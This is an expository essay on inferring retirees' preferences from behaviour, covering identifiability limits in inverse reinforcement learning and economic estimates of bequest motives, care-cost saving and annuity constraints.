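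Identifying preferences is harder in retirement than with a random matrix. Rolland and colleagues also prove that if the state includes a variable that no one's actions affect, the reward cannot be identified from any number of people in any number of environments. Interest rates are roughly such a variable for a retiree. She may enjoy years of high rates for their own sake, but she can't bring them about, so her choices cannot reveal whether she does. Not knowing this doesn't hinder predictions of what she will do, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how well off she is.

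Rolland and colleagues studied a standard model of a firm's investment, in which productivity varies regardless of what the firm does. With 400 states, the rank was 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. Even so, the rewards that fitted two environments gave the right behaviour in a third, where productivity was far more volatile. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (sales, capital and investment), they could identify the weights exactly from the data. Economists make the same kind of assumption when they choose a formula for the value of a bequest, so the accuracy of their estimates depends on that formula.

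To use these results on annuities, a researcher needs people who share a reward but live under different rules. Retirees in two countries face different pensions and prices, but they may also feel differently about their children. Comparing the same retirees before and after a reform would be better, but most people make this decision only once. The environments also have to differ substantially. Cao and colleagues warn that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

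Above all, the method assumes that the learner knows how people plan and what they believe. The regretter would pass every test in this section because her choices fit a single reward, the giver's, in every environment.

### When the learner must infer the planner too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) dropped the assumption of a known planner in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assumed instead that the learner knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every possible state, so more behavioural data would not help it work out anything it still doesn't know.

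They then describe a person as a planner and a reward, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into behaviour. A pair is compatible with the person if the planner, given that reward, produces the person's behaviour. Every reward is compatible with every person, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and simply outputs that person's behaviour.

This matters because the learner cannot act safely without knowing the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem about regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for a given reward. Whatever the learner does on the person's behalf, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the worst possible, and so far nothing rules that reward out.

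Scientists meet this situation all the time, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they respond by preferring simple ones. The central claim of the paper is that this does not help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Applied to a retiree who refuses an annuity, their three simplest explanations would be roughly these:

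- She values nothing, and refusing is just what she does.
- She values refusing, and she does whatever she values most at that moment.
- She hates refusing, and she always does what she hates most.

All three explanations are absurd, but they are about as short as an explanation can be. In any compatible pair, applying the planner to the reward produces her behaviour and takes only a few lines of code, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. A few lines of code can also build each absurd pair from her behaviour, so none of the three is much more complex than the behaviour. By the same reasoning, we cannot use simplicity to distinguish a person's true reward from its opposite, because reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program.

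The last premise is that the sensible explanation, which people would accept as a fair account of her wants and weaknesses, is more complex than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but label it a conjecture. A sensible explanation must include a lot of detail about bias, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements of what is rational, which vary between cultures and people, and even with the order of the questions. Many people have also looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour, and nobody has found one yet. If the conjecture holds, a learner that favours simple explanations will rank the absurd ones above the sensible one.

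This last premise is the weakest. When *Occam's razor is insufficient* (2018) was submitted to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, one reviewer objected that it assumed the sensible pair to be complex without justifying it. The reviewer also noted that "among the simplest" means little if the constant that defines it is large, since the number of pairs that qualify grows exponentially with the constant. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer found the assumption convincing and raised the paper's score. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no human data, and that existing methods work well enough in practice even though everyone knows the reward is ambiguous. The second complaint is fair if the goal is to copy a skilled driver, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a retiree is making a mistake.

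Changing the definition of simplicity does not solve the learner's problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the problem remains when simplicity depends on a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but it would not exclude a pair that uses one of them in half of the states and another in the rest.

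A more natural objection is that real learners know a lot about people besides how they act in one kind of decision. People judge each other's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable. They call these normative assumptions and hold that observation alone cannot supply them. Asking the retiree does not avoid the problem, because what she says is also behaviour. A learner that takes "I want to leave something to my daughter" as evidence of her reward, and not as one more habit, is already assuming something about how speech relates to values. This is a very good assumption, and a learner should make it.

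Examining how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have misjudged his hand. Her call is the same in both cases, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell which she wanted by checking whether she relied on the odds or on Bob's manner. But the observer would need to know what the parts of the procedure stood for, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

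The theorem is therefore correct, but it applies to a learner that assumes nothing about people except that simple explanations are better, and nobody would want to build such a learner. Even weak assumptions about people rule out a retiree who always does what she hates most, but they don't rule out the regretter. The regretter and the giver are both ordinary people, so a learner needs a specific assumption or specific evidence to choose between them.

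### What has been proved since

Most later theory has kept the planner fixed and measured how much ambiguity about the reward remains. Skalse and Abate describe this ambiguity exactly for the three planners that IRL algorithms usually assume. All three discount the future exponentially, by the same factor each year, but psychologists find that people's discounting is closer to hyperbolic, with strong impatience over short delays and weaker impatience over long ones. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when people do not discount exponentially, IRL generally cannot learn enough about the reward to identify the best policy. This is worse than the ambiguity from shaping, which leaves the best policy in the original environment unchanged.

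Beliefs are ambiguous as well. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much behaviour reveals about a person's or machine's model of the world, including beliefs about what causes what. Several models usually fit the same behaviour, so the paper works out which actions remain possible in a new situation. For the doubter and the self-insurer, that would mean predicting only that a guarantee may or may not lead to a purchase.

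*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) offers an encouraging result about people who find it costly to learn about their options and decide how much attention to pay. In its benchmark case, where people have no hidden tastes, choices reveal the value of one option and the cost of attention, even if people start with false beliefs that the researcher does not know. Without knowing those beliefs, the researcher can establish only some features of the other option's value. But if other information settles that value, the choices also reveal the beliefs.

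This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the model assumes a way of planning in which people weigh the cost of attention correctly. It also needs data in which something observable changes the value of one option but not the other. With that assumption and those data, a researcher could in principle find out that the doubter distrusts her insurer. The researcher still could not identify the regretter's mistake, because it lies in the planning that the model assumes is sound. Rawat and Rust report little work so far on inferring the rewards of people who plan imperfectly, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from bad planning or false beliefs.

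## Bequest motives and saving for the cost of care

Economists usually assume that retirees plan well and hold accurate beliefs. Under that assumption, the two leading explanations for why retirees leave savings unspent and don't buy annuities are that they want to leave bequests and that they fear the cost of care. Economists have tried for about fifteen years to measure how much each motive matters, most recently with the help of a neural network.

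### What a bequest motive is

A retiree has a bequest motive if her reward function contains a term that rises with the money she leaves at death. Most economists choose a formula that makes bequests a luxury good, so that people with little money leave nothing on purpose and richer people leave a growing share of what they have. Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, uses a formula of this kind. With the symbols slightly simplified, the value of spending c and the value of leaving a bequest b are

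u(c) = c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

v(b) = k^γ (kT + b)^(1−γ) / (1−γ), where k = φ/(1−φ)

Here γ measures aversion to risk, and T and φ describe the bequest motive. Their meaning is clearest for someone who knows she is in her last year and has W to divide between her own spending and her heirs. Another dollar is worth c^(−γ) to her if she spends it and (T + b/k)^(−γ) if she leaves it. While her spending is below T, the dollar is worth more to her spent, so she leaves nothing. Beyond that point she keeps the two values equal, which gives

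b = φ(W − T)

So T is the amount she spends before she starts to give, and φ is the share of each further dollar that goes to her heirs. Lockwood's main estimates for single American retirees are $17,100 for T and 0.96 for φ. With these values, someone with $15,000 would leave nothing, and someone with $50,000 would leave about $31,600.

Leaving an estate doesn't prove that a retiree had a bequest motive. In the earlier two-period example, half of the retirees who kept their own savings died with 33.3 unspent, although none of them cared about heirs. Economists call such bequests accidental. Lockwood instead describes incidental bequests, money that a retiree set aside for other risks but was glad to leave if she didn't need it.

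A strategic bequest is closer to a payment. A parent offers her children the prospect of an inheritance so that they will visit her or look after her. She values the attention, so a learner that included the inheritance itself in her reward would keep saving for her children even after they had stopped coming. A model can explain precautionary saving, which means keeping wealth in case of future costs, without a bequest term.

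### Why slow spending fits both motives

The cost of care is the greatest financial risk older Americans face. Lockwood cites estimates that more than half of 50-year-olds will live in a nursing home at some point, and that a private room cost about $84,000 a year in 2010. Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, covers little of this. Medicaid, the programme for people with little money, pays only once residents have spent nearly all their savings.

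Money in a savings account pays for care if its owner needs care and goes to her heirs if she doesn't. This makes saving very hard to interpret, as a small example shows. A retiree has 100, spends c now and keeps s. Later she needs care with a chance of 0.4, and spends s on it. Otherwise she dies and leaves s to her heirs. If x is the weight she puts on good care and w the weight she puts on her estate, she maximizes

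ln c + (0.4x + 0.6w) ln s

Her best plan sets s/c equal to 0.4x + 0.6w. A worrier fears poor care and has no interest in leaving an estate (x = 2, w = 0), while a benefactor is less concerned about her own care and more concerned about her heirs (x = 0.5, w = 1). For both, 0.4x + 0.6w equals 0.8, so both save 44.4. We therefore couldn't tell the two types apart from their savings, however many such people we observed.

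Now an insurer offers a fair policy that pays 2.5 for each unit of premium if the buyer needs care, and nothing otherwise. Moving a first small unit of savings into the policy adds 1.5 to what she can spend on care if she needs it, and takes 1 from her estate if she doesn't. The move is worthwhile if 0.4 × 1.5x exceeds 0.6w, which simplifies to x > w. The worrier therefore buys the policy and the benefactor doesn't, so their insurance choices distinguish them even though they save the same amount. Most of the progress since 2010 has come from finding additional evidence of this kind.

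### Evidence from insurance, surveys and couples

De Nardi, French and Jones set the terms of the debate in 2010 with *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, which relied on savings. They fitted a model of single retirees to AHEAD, a survey of Americans who were at least 70 when it began, by choosing the parameters that brought simulated median wealth closest to the real medians for people grouped by age, income and year. Out-of-pocket medical costs rise quickly with age and income, and they concluded that for many people the risk of living long and needing expensive care matters more than the wish to leave money. In their preferred estimates, the bequest motive starts only above $36,215.

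That conclusion was less firm than it looked. The standard error on the parameter that makes bequests a luxury was larger than the estimate. Lockwood later found that median wealth alone can't settle the question, because a model fitted to it does almost equally well whether or not it includes a wish to leave money. The same difficulty arose with the worrier and the benefactor.

Lockwood's remedy was to fit one model to both savings and long-term-care insurance. The data cover 3,386 single retirees in the Health and Retirement Study from 1998 to 2008. In the model, each retiree decides once whether to buy a typical care policy with an 18% load, then chooses how much to spend each year. Lockwood estimates the model by matching 75 statistics on wealth and the share of people who own care insurance in each quarter of the wealth distribution. Overall, 5.6% of the retirees own this insurance.

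Without a bequest motive, the model can match retirees' slow spending only if they are very afraid of running out of money. But people that afraid would buy insurance. When Lockwood fitted this version to median wealth, it predicted that 40.1% would own a policy. With a bequest motive, the main estimates predict 4.3% and match most of the wealth data. A test of overall fit rejects both versions at the 5% level, but the evidence against the version without a bequest motive (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹) is much stronger than the evidence against the version with one (p = 0.03).

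A bequest motive lowers the demand for insurance because people who save for care themselves also value leaving whatever they don't spend. Lockwood considers a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 and an income of $20,000 a year. If she has no bequest motive but saves as real retirees do, she would pay up to $97,700 just for the right to buy a typical policy, because insurance would free her to spend money she otherwise has to hold back. Without insurance, she leaves an average of $103,600 as a bequest she doesn't value. If she has the estimated bequest motive, she gives up little by holding money back, and someone would have to pay her about $7,400 to take the policy.

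The same reasoning applies to annuities. Lockwood had argued in 2012 that even a modest bequest motive could greatly reduce demand for them at market prices, and the 2018 paper tests this claim. Lockwood estimated the model without using any information about annuities, then simulated the sale of an annuity paying $5,000 a year with a 10% load. The model with a bequest motive predicts that 6.1% of retirees would own one, compared with an actual rate of 7.1% among single retirees in their seventies. The version without the motive, fitted to median wealth, predicts 33.8%.

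Researchers can also ask people what they would do. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2011), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?*, combined data on saving with hypothetical questions about particular circumstances, which economists call strategic survey questions. They wanted to isolate public care aversion, the dislike of ending up in care that the government pays for. A hypothetical question can separate saving for care from saving for heirs. For example, researchers might ask a respondent to divide a sum in advance between a fund that pays only for private care and a fund that only her heirs can open. If these funds were all they had, the worrier would put everything into the care fund, and the benefactor would put three quarters into the fund for her heirs.

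Ameriks and colleagues found both a strong aversion to public care and bequest motives that extend well into the middle class. A 2020 study by Ameriks and other colleagues, *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving*, used such questions again and attributed a large role to the wish to be able to pay for care. Behaviour alone gives little information about this aversion. Lockwood assumes that private residential care is worth $20,000 a year of ordinary spending to the person who receives it. The estimated value of public care is then $19,100 in the main estimates but only $6,200 when Lockwood fixes the discount factor at a more usual value, while the bequest motive changes much less. Hypothetical funds are also certain to pay out, so distrust of insurers shouldn't affect the answers, provided that respondents accept the premise.

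Most of this work left out married people, who hold much of the wealth. In *Why Do Couples and Singles Save during Retirement?*, De Nardi, French and colleagues (2025) modelled both groups and found that most households save more for medical costs than for bequests, but that couples and richer households save more for bequests. In a 2023 draft by De Nardi and colleagues, which gives figures for 4,634 households, removing the bequest motive from the model lowers average wealth by 14.8%. Removing medical costs lowers it by 3.1%, and removing both lowers it by 42.5%.

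The two separate effects add up to less than half of the joint one because the same money serves both purposes. Without a bequest motive, retirees still need most of their savings for care, and if care were free, they would still want to leave an estate. The share of wealth due to bequests therefore depends on which is removed first. It is 14.8% if the bequest motive is removed first, but if medical costs are removed first, the bequest motive accounts for the remaining 39.4 percentage points.

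### A preference learner at work

Kaji and Manresa (2025), in *Why Do the Elderly Save?*, returned to the 2010 model and the same survey with a method from machine learning. Their sample is 3,259 single retirees, of whom 2,667 are women, with wealth recorded every two years from 1996 to 2006. In the terms of inverse reinforcement learning, they treat the environment as known and the planner as perfect. They take the probabilities of illness, death and medical bills from the 2010 study, fix the discount factor at 0.97, and assume that public programmes guarantee each person $4,500 of spending a year. They infer only the reward, which has one unknown parameter for risk aversion and two for the bequest motive. The bequest function is Lockwood's in different symbols.

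The method is a contest between a generator and a discriminator. The generator is the economic model, which produces simulated retirees. The discriminator is a small neural network that looks at one person's history and outputs D, the probability that the person is real. For a given set of preferences θ, the discriminator's score is

average of ln D over real retirees + average of ln(1 − D) over simulated retirees

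The estimate is the θ that makes the best possible discriminator do as badly as possible:

1. Guess θ, solve the model, and simulate a population.
2. Train the network to tell simulated people from real ones, and record its score.
3. Change θ slightly in each direction to see which change lowers the score.
4. Move θ that way and return to step 1, until no small change helps.

The network scores 0 if it separates the two groups perfectly, and 2 ln ½, or −1.386, if it can only guess and sets D to ½ for everyone. If simulated retirees save too little in their eighties, for example, the network will use that to distinguish them, and the next choice of θ will correct the shortfall.

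Adversarial estimation is attractive because researchers don't have to decide beforehand which features of the data to match. Kaji, Manresa and Pouliot (2020) show in *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* that, with a simple logistic discriminator, the method is equivalent in large samples to matching averages with the best weights. With a rich enough discriminator, it becomes as precise as maximum likelihood without computing the likelihood. It also copes better with many features at once. In a toy problem with 200 observations, matching eleven averages the usual way gave a standard error eight times that of maximum likelihood, compared with three times for the adversarial estimator.

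Ho and Ermon introduced a similar method, generative adversarial imitation learning, in 2016. Both methods borrow the contest from generative adversarial networks. In imitation learning, the generator is a neural network that chooses actions, and training continues until its behaviour is hard to tell from a person's. This yields a policy that copies her behaviour but doesn't describe what she wants. Kaji and Manresa's generator can behave only as a rational retiree with some set of preferences would, so training it yields an estimate of the retiree's preferences.

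The 2025 paper's main innovation is to give the discriminator each person's sex and health history. An illness in old age makes a retiree less likely to reach her late nineties, when medical bills rise sharply. If she was saving for those bills, she now has less reason to save, but if she was saving for her heirs, she has more. Among better-off retirees in their eighties, men who fell ill drew on their savings much more than men who stayed healthy, even though their medical spending was similar. The difference was much smaller among women, who live longer.

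Using only data on wealth, income, age and survival, Kaji and Manresa estimate that people want to leave bequests once they have more than $4,243, and would leave 80 cents of each dollar above that. Adding data on sex and health lowers the threshold to $1,320, with a 95% interval from $804 to $4,576, and raises the share to 88 cents. About 78% of the sample had more than $1,320 shortly before death. The 2010 study also estimated a share of 88 cents, but its threshold was $36,215, which implied that mainly the rich had a bequest motive.

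To see how much saving the bequest motive explains, Kaji and Manresa removed it from the model and reran the simulation. Wealth shortly before death fell by 13.7 to 19.2%, depending on income. The table compares this with the same exercise using the 2010 estimates. Wealth is the total for all members of each group.

| Lifetime income | Real wealth before death | Simulated, 2025 estimates | Change without bequest motive | Simulated, 2010 estimates | Change without bequest motive |
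|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $18.2m | $20.4m | −13.7% | $16.5m | −1.1% |
| Second fifth | $25.3m | $26.4m | −18.1% | $19.7m | −0.3% |
| Middle fifth | $42.0m | $51.3m | −17.1% | $38.2m | −2.1% |
| Fourth fifth | $50.5m | $62.7m | −19.2% | $42.7m | −0.7% |
| Highest fifth | $85.8m | $110.4m | −13.7% | $83.8m | −0.5% |

Removing uncertainty about medical bills, while keeping their typical level, lowers wealth by 7.6% in the lowest fifth and 18.3% in the highest. So bequest motives and medical costs are about equally important in the new estimates, whereas medical costs explained nearly all saving in the 2010 estimates.

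Kaji and Manresa tested the method on simulated data before applying it to real people. They chose a set of preferences, simulated 100 populations of 20,000 retirees who had them, and found that the estimator could recover them. With health and sex included and the more flexible of two discriminators, the average estimate of risk aversion was 3.82, against a true value of 3.80. The average estimate of the share of a dollar that a dying retiree keeps for herself was 0.247, against a true value of 0.250.

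These results deserve some caution. Each search began from a random point centred on the true answer, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether the method would reach that answer from a bad guess. The artificial populations were also about six times the size of the real sample. The additional information helped less with the bequest motive than one might expect. It cut the width of the 95% range for risk aversion from 1.34 to 0.46, but the width for the share kept at death only fell from 0.106 to 0.099. Kaji and Manresa report that the threshold did become more precise.

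### What the estimate may have absorbed

The more serious limitation is that the artificial retirees behaved exactly as the model assumes. They knew their chances of illness and death, planned perfectly, and had no motive the model leaves out. Recovering their preferences shows that the estimator works when its assumptions are true. Kaji and colleagues explain that if no preferences make the model match reality, the estimator converges on the ones whose simulated data are hardest to distinguish from the real data. These best-fitting preferences may not be the ones people have.

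The model shows signs of being wrong in some respect. On artificial data, the discriminator's score fell almost to −1.386, the value for pure guessing. On the real data it stopped at −0.78 (the paper's text gives −0.87). A score of −0.78 means the network typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 68%, so it could often tell real retirees from simulated ones. This evidence isn't conclusive, because an overfitted network, one that has memorized accidents of the sample, would produce a similar score. But the table also suggests a problem with the model, since the simulated retirees die with too much money in every income group, by 4% in the second fifth and 29% in the highest. The 2010 estimates err in the other direction, and by less on average.

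An estimated bequest motive in Kaji and Manresa's model could partly reflect distrust of the government. The model assumes that everyone counts on $4,500 a year from it whatever happens. A retiree who doubts this will save more than the model predicts, and her extra saving will show up in the estimates as risk aversion or a wish to leave money. Distrust of insurers is a less plausible explanation, because nobody in the model can buy an annuity or care insurance. A real retiree who refuses both because she distrusts the seller therefore faces the same choice between spending and saving as her simulated counterpart.

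Mistaken beliefs about health would distort the estimate more directly, because Kaji and Manresa rely on how people respond to illness. Suppose a man falls ill at 85 and doesn't realize how much this shortens his life. He goes on saving for the bills he expects at 97. Because the model assumes he knows his true chances, it can fit his saving only with a stronger bequest motive. If he instead overreacted to the illness and spent freely, the model would understate his bequest motive. The error could therefore go either way, and data on savings and health won't show which. Retirees who simply find it hard to draw on their capital would push the estimate up.

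Structural economists reasonably reply that an explanation should also account for behaviour it was not fitted to, and that errors rarely produce the right pattern across several choices. Lockwood makes this argument in detail. Retirees save a lot, but few buy care insurance. Believing that Medicare pays for nursing homes, underestimating the chance of needing one, or giving too little thought to the future would each explain the lack of insurance, but would also lead retirees to save less. A bequest motive fits both choices because it raises saving and lowers insurance.

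Distrust of insurers has the same double effect, because someone who fears the cost of care but doubts that a policy will pay has to rely on her own savings. Lockwood tests this by adding a chance that the policy vanishes at age 70 or 75, after the buyer has paid years of premiums but before she is likely to claim. Without a bequest motive, the model fits both saving and insurance only if the chance of losing the policy is above 75%. Similarly, the worrier in the small example refuses fair insurance only if she thinks the chance of being paid is below 40%.

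It is hard to believe that most retirees are so suspicious, so distrust alone is a poor explanation. But Lockwood tested only whether distrust could replace the bequest motive entirely, not how much smaller the estimated motive would be if retirees had both. Suppose a retiree in the example has x = 1.2 and w = 0.53, and saves 44.4 like the others. She would buy the policy if she trusted the insurer, but refuses if she thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it won't pay. A learner that assumes she trusts the insurer can explain both her saving and her refusal only if w is at least 0.8, which overstates her wish to leave money by at least half.

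The success with annuities is impressive, but it can't settle this point, because anything that puts people off annuities is likely to put them off care insurance too. Both mean handing money to an insurer for a promise that may take decades to fall due. Even a crude alternative does fairly well. If retirees have no bequest motive and only one in seven ever seriously considers either product, Lockwood's predictions fall from 40.1% to 5.7% for care insurance and from 33.8% to 4.8% for annuities, not far from the observed 5.6% and 7.1%. But without a bequest motive, the model predicts too much saving by middle-class retirees relative to both richer and poorer ones, and Lockwood rejects it on the wealth data alone.

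Kaji and Manresa also point out that other recent studies attribute a similar share of savings to bequests, roughly 10 to 25%. They describe Lockwood's estimate as drawing on annuity choices, though Lockwood fitted the model to care insurance and kept annuities to test it. The agreement between studies gives the estimates some support, but the studies use closely related models, and several draw on the same surveys, so they could share an error.

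The best evidence that the bequest motive is real is that some people leave money to other heirs while their husband or wife is still alive. When one member of a couple dies, De Nardi and colleagues find that household wealth falls by about $160,000 on average compared with similar couples. *Couples' and Singles' Savings After Retirement* (De Nardi, French and Jones 2015), an early stage of this research, attributed a large share of the drop to medical costs. With better measurement, the 2023 draft attributes 14% of it to medical and other end-of-life costs, and a larger share to money that goes to children and other heirs. Such gifts occur at 31% of first deaths and average $248,300. The estimated model reproduces the fall in wealth, although it was not fitted to match it. Distrust of insurers can't explain these gifts, and neither can fear of care costs, because the survivor still faces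 those costs and has less money to meet them.

People without children leave money to someone other than their spouse at 40% of first deaths, compared with 30% for parents, and the two groups' savings grow at much the same rate. The gifts therefore do not show that parents save specifically for their children. These facts fit the formula De Nardi and colleagues use, which rewards the size of a bequest regardless of who receives it. The formula also makes the motive harder to check, because economists can no longer treat childless retirees as a comparison group with no wish to leave money.

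## Hidden constraints and missing options

A bequest motive is part of what a retiree values, but she may also refuse an annuity because of her circumstances. A hidden constraint is a limit on what a person can do, or a state she is in, that the observer's data omit. For example, her workplace pension plan may not offer an annuity, or she may already have a pension that covers her bills, in which case she could buy an annuity but would gain little from it.

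A retiree may have no annuity because her plan doesn't offer one or because she dislikes annuities, and the record of her choices is the same in both cases. Her behavior will differ only if the plan or the incentives change. If the plan adds an annuity, she may buy it as soon as it is available, unless she dislikes annuities. A large enough bonus for buying one might persuade her despite her dislike, but it has no effect if her plan doesn't offer one.

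### How much the constraints explain

Pashchenko (2010), in *Accounting for non-annuitization*, put most of the proposed constraints into one model of single American retirees. They start at age 70 with the savings and pensions of real people in the AHEAD survey, and face uncertain lifespans and medical bills. In the baseline, each retiree pays an annuity price based on her own health and income, can spend the value of her house, can buy as small an annuity as she likes, and has no bequest motive. Pashchenko then changed one feature at a time.

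| Version of the model | All who buy at 70 | Lowest-income fifth | Highest-income fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 76.3% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| One price for everyone of the same age | 72.5% | 30.8% | 93.5% |
| Bequest motive | 71.9% | 40.6% | 69.0% |
| More generous safety net | 53.1% | 8.6% | 82.9% |
| House cannot be spent | 73.2% | 30.5% | 77.5% |
| Minimum purchase | 39.9% | 23.9% | 57.4% |
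| Minimum purchase, and house cannot be spent | 24.2% | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| All of these together | 19.6% | 1.9% | 35.3% |
| Real retirees aged 70 to 80 | 6.2% | 1.2% | 13.0% |

Even the baseline includes Social Security and employer pensions. To measure their effect, Pashchenko used a simpler version without medical bills, in which 75.3% of retirees buy annuities. When the model replaces their pensions with the same value in cash, 91.0% do. Outside the lowest-income fifth, the retirees who buy no annuities already hold about 90% of their resources as lifetime income. An observer who could see their savings but not their pensions would think they had turned down insurance that they already had.

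The minimum purchase has the largest effect of any single change. In the model, the smallest annuity that insurers sell pays $2,500 a year and costs a 70-year-old about $25,000. Many retirees want a smaller one, so they buy nothing. Preventing retirees from spending their housing wealth lowers participation by 3 percentage points on its own, but by 16 points when there is also a minimum purchase. As with bequests and medical costs, the share each factor explains depends on which one the researcher adds first.

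The safety net matters most to people with low incomes. The government guarantees everyone a minimum level of spending. The table's more generous version raises that minimum from $2,663 to $6,000 a year. This guarantee gives poor retirees free insurance against outliving their savings. It also makes an annuity less useful to someone with a care bill she can't pay, because each dollar of annuity income reduces her government help by a dollar.

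When insurers can see only a buyer's age, a retiree in bad health in the lowest-income fifth pays 73% more for an annuity than the fair price for her, while a healthy retiree in the highest fifth pays 13% less. These prices lead some poor retirees to leave the market and some rich ones to enter, so total participation hardly changes. A learner that assumed everyone faced a fair price would wrongly infer that the poor retirees who left dislike annuities, when they left because of the price.

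*What Factors Can Explain Low Annuity Market Participation Rate Among U.S. Retirees?* (Pashchenko, 2020) summarizes the final version of this research, published in 2013. In the model, 97% of retirees buy an annuity when there are no obstacles, and 20% do when all the obstacles are present. Participation falls to 7.5% when the minimum purchase is higher and businesses and vehicles also count as wealth that retirees can't convert. Pashchenko removes the obstacles one at a time from the full model and ranks existing lifetime income as the most important, followed by illiquid housing, minimum purchases and bequest motives.

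Pashchenko concludes that these factors together can explain the puzzle. They do explain why poor retirees don't buy annuities. But in the 2010 model, 35.3% of the highest-income fifth still buy them with every obstacle in place, nearly three times the real share. A minimum purchase or a safety net affects these people least. A stronger bequest motive would lower their demand, but Pashchenko (2012), in a later draft of *Accounting for non-annuitization*, finds that a model with a strong bequest motive can't reproduce the real pattern, in which people with high incomes buy the most annuities.

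### Care bills and money that is locked up

Economists disagree most about the risk of a large bill arriving while a retiree's money is locked up in an annuity. Peijnenburg, Nijman and Werker (2010), in *The Annuity Puzzle Remains a Puzzle*, found that this risk hardly matters if bills are moderate. Because out-of-pocket health costs are small in Europe, they left these out and gave simulated retirees other unexpected expenses, averaging 10% of the income that full annuitization would provide. Putting nearly all wealth into annuities at 65 was still best, because retirees could build up a reserve from their annuity income.

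Peijnenburg, Nijman and Werker (2017), in *Health cost risk*, reached the opposite result using estimates of American medical costs. They found that retirees who face these costs should voluntarily annuitize none of their liquid wealth, while retirees who don't should annuitize 90%. The difference comes from large bills early in retirement, before retirees have had time to save. Costs that arrive more than about five years after the annuity purchase have little effect. Under a different set of estimates, with smaller early bills, medical costs did not reduce demand for annuities.

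Pang and Warshawsky (2008), in *Optimizing the Equity-Bond-Annuity Portfolio in Retirement*, found that the risk of health spending increases demand for annuities because households respond to it by moving from shares into safer assets. In their model, retirees can buy more annuities every year, whereas the main model in *Health cost risk* allows a purchase only at retirement. The risk of care bills can therefore make annuities more or less attractive, depending on when the bills come and when people can buy.

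In *Optimal Annuitization with Stochastic Mortality and Correlated Medical Costs*, Reichling and Smetters (2015) identified a problem that would remain even if retirees could borrow freely against their annuities. An illness that shortens a retiree's life reduces the value of her annuity, because she will collect fewer payments, and it often brings uninsured bills at the same time. A new retiree can lose 35% of her annuity's value this way, while money in a savings account keeps its value. Reichling and Smetters calculate that between 64% and 76% of households should hold no annuity, even with fair prices, no transaction costs and no bequest motive. Adding management fees and bequest motives raises that share to at least 90%.

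These models differ mainly in the risks people face, yet the optimal share of wealth to annuitize ranges from almost all to none. A learner that assumes the wrong care costs could therefore reach almost any conclusion about what retirees value.

In *Health cost risk*, a healthy woman loses at most 1% of her welfare by annuitizing any share of her total wealth between 41% and 94%. When options are this close, her choice reveals very little about her preferences. In the earlier two-period example, a gain of 1% in one period's spending adds about 0.01 to utility. With σ at 0.1, the softmax rule predicts that only 52% of people would choose the better option, so a minor inconvenience could easily change which option someone chooses.

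But health costs can't explain why people don't buy annuities later in life. After age 75, the best plan in that model keeps about 90% of total wealth in annuities, including pensions, while real retirees keep about 75%.

### Annuities that nobody offers

In the models above, every retiree can find an insurer willing to sell her an annuity, but real retirees often see no offer. Hershfield and colleagues explain that most 401(k) plans, the usual workplace retirement accounts in American companies, have not included annuities. An employer that chooses an insurer risks a lawsuit if the insurer later fails, and can avoid that risk by not offering annuities. Outside the workplace, a financial adviser or agent often brings up annuities first, so a retiree whose adviser never mentions them may never consider one.

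Workers are getting more annuity options. In December 2025, the fund company Vanguard and the insurer TIAA announced that they intend to put annuities inside some of the funds that workplace plans use. But Hershfield and colleagues report that workers rarely choose annuity income even when their plan offers it, so a lack of access can't fully explain why so few choose it.

Inflation-linked annuities are also scarce and expensive. A fixed payment loses purchasing power, which makes it less attractive to someone who may live another thirty years. But *The Annuity Puzzle Remains a Puzzle* finds that retirees who can buy only fixed annuities should still annuitize nearly all their wealth and save some of the income for later. For the median retiree, these savings peak at around age 84, at about a quarter of her initial wealth. The lack of inflation-linked annuities therefore makes retirees worse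 off, but it isn't a good reason to refuse fixed ones.

### Different menus in Britain and Chile

Rule changes can help separate constraints from preferences. Until April 2015, British rules effectively required many people to turn their pension savings into an annuity. Since then, they have been free to withdraw the money from age 55. Annuity purchases fell after the reform, so many earlier purchases had reflected the rules rather than a preference for annuities. A learner trained on British choices from before 2015, without information about the rules, would have inferred a strong preference for lifetime income.

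We can't tell from the fall why people prefer to keep their money. They may want to leave it to their children or save it for emergencies, or they may be making a mistake. Peijnenburg and colleagues predict that letting retirees choose when to annuitize would raise welfare by at most 2.5%, so they think a sensible retiree could want this freedom but would gain little from it.

Later British sales are harder to interpret because interest rates have changed too. If an insurer paid out £100,000 evenly over 20 years, a rise in interest rates from 2% to 5% would increase the yearly income from about £6,100 to £8,000. Annuities then look much more generous, but the retiree could get the same increase from bonds. Sales could therefore recover because of higher rates, even if retirees were no keener to insure against a long life.

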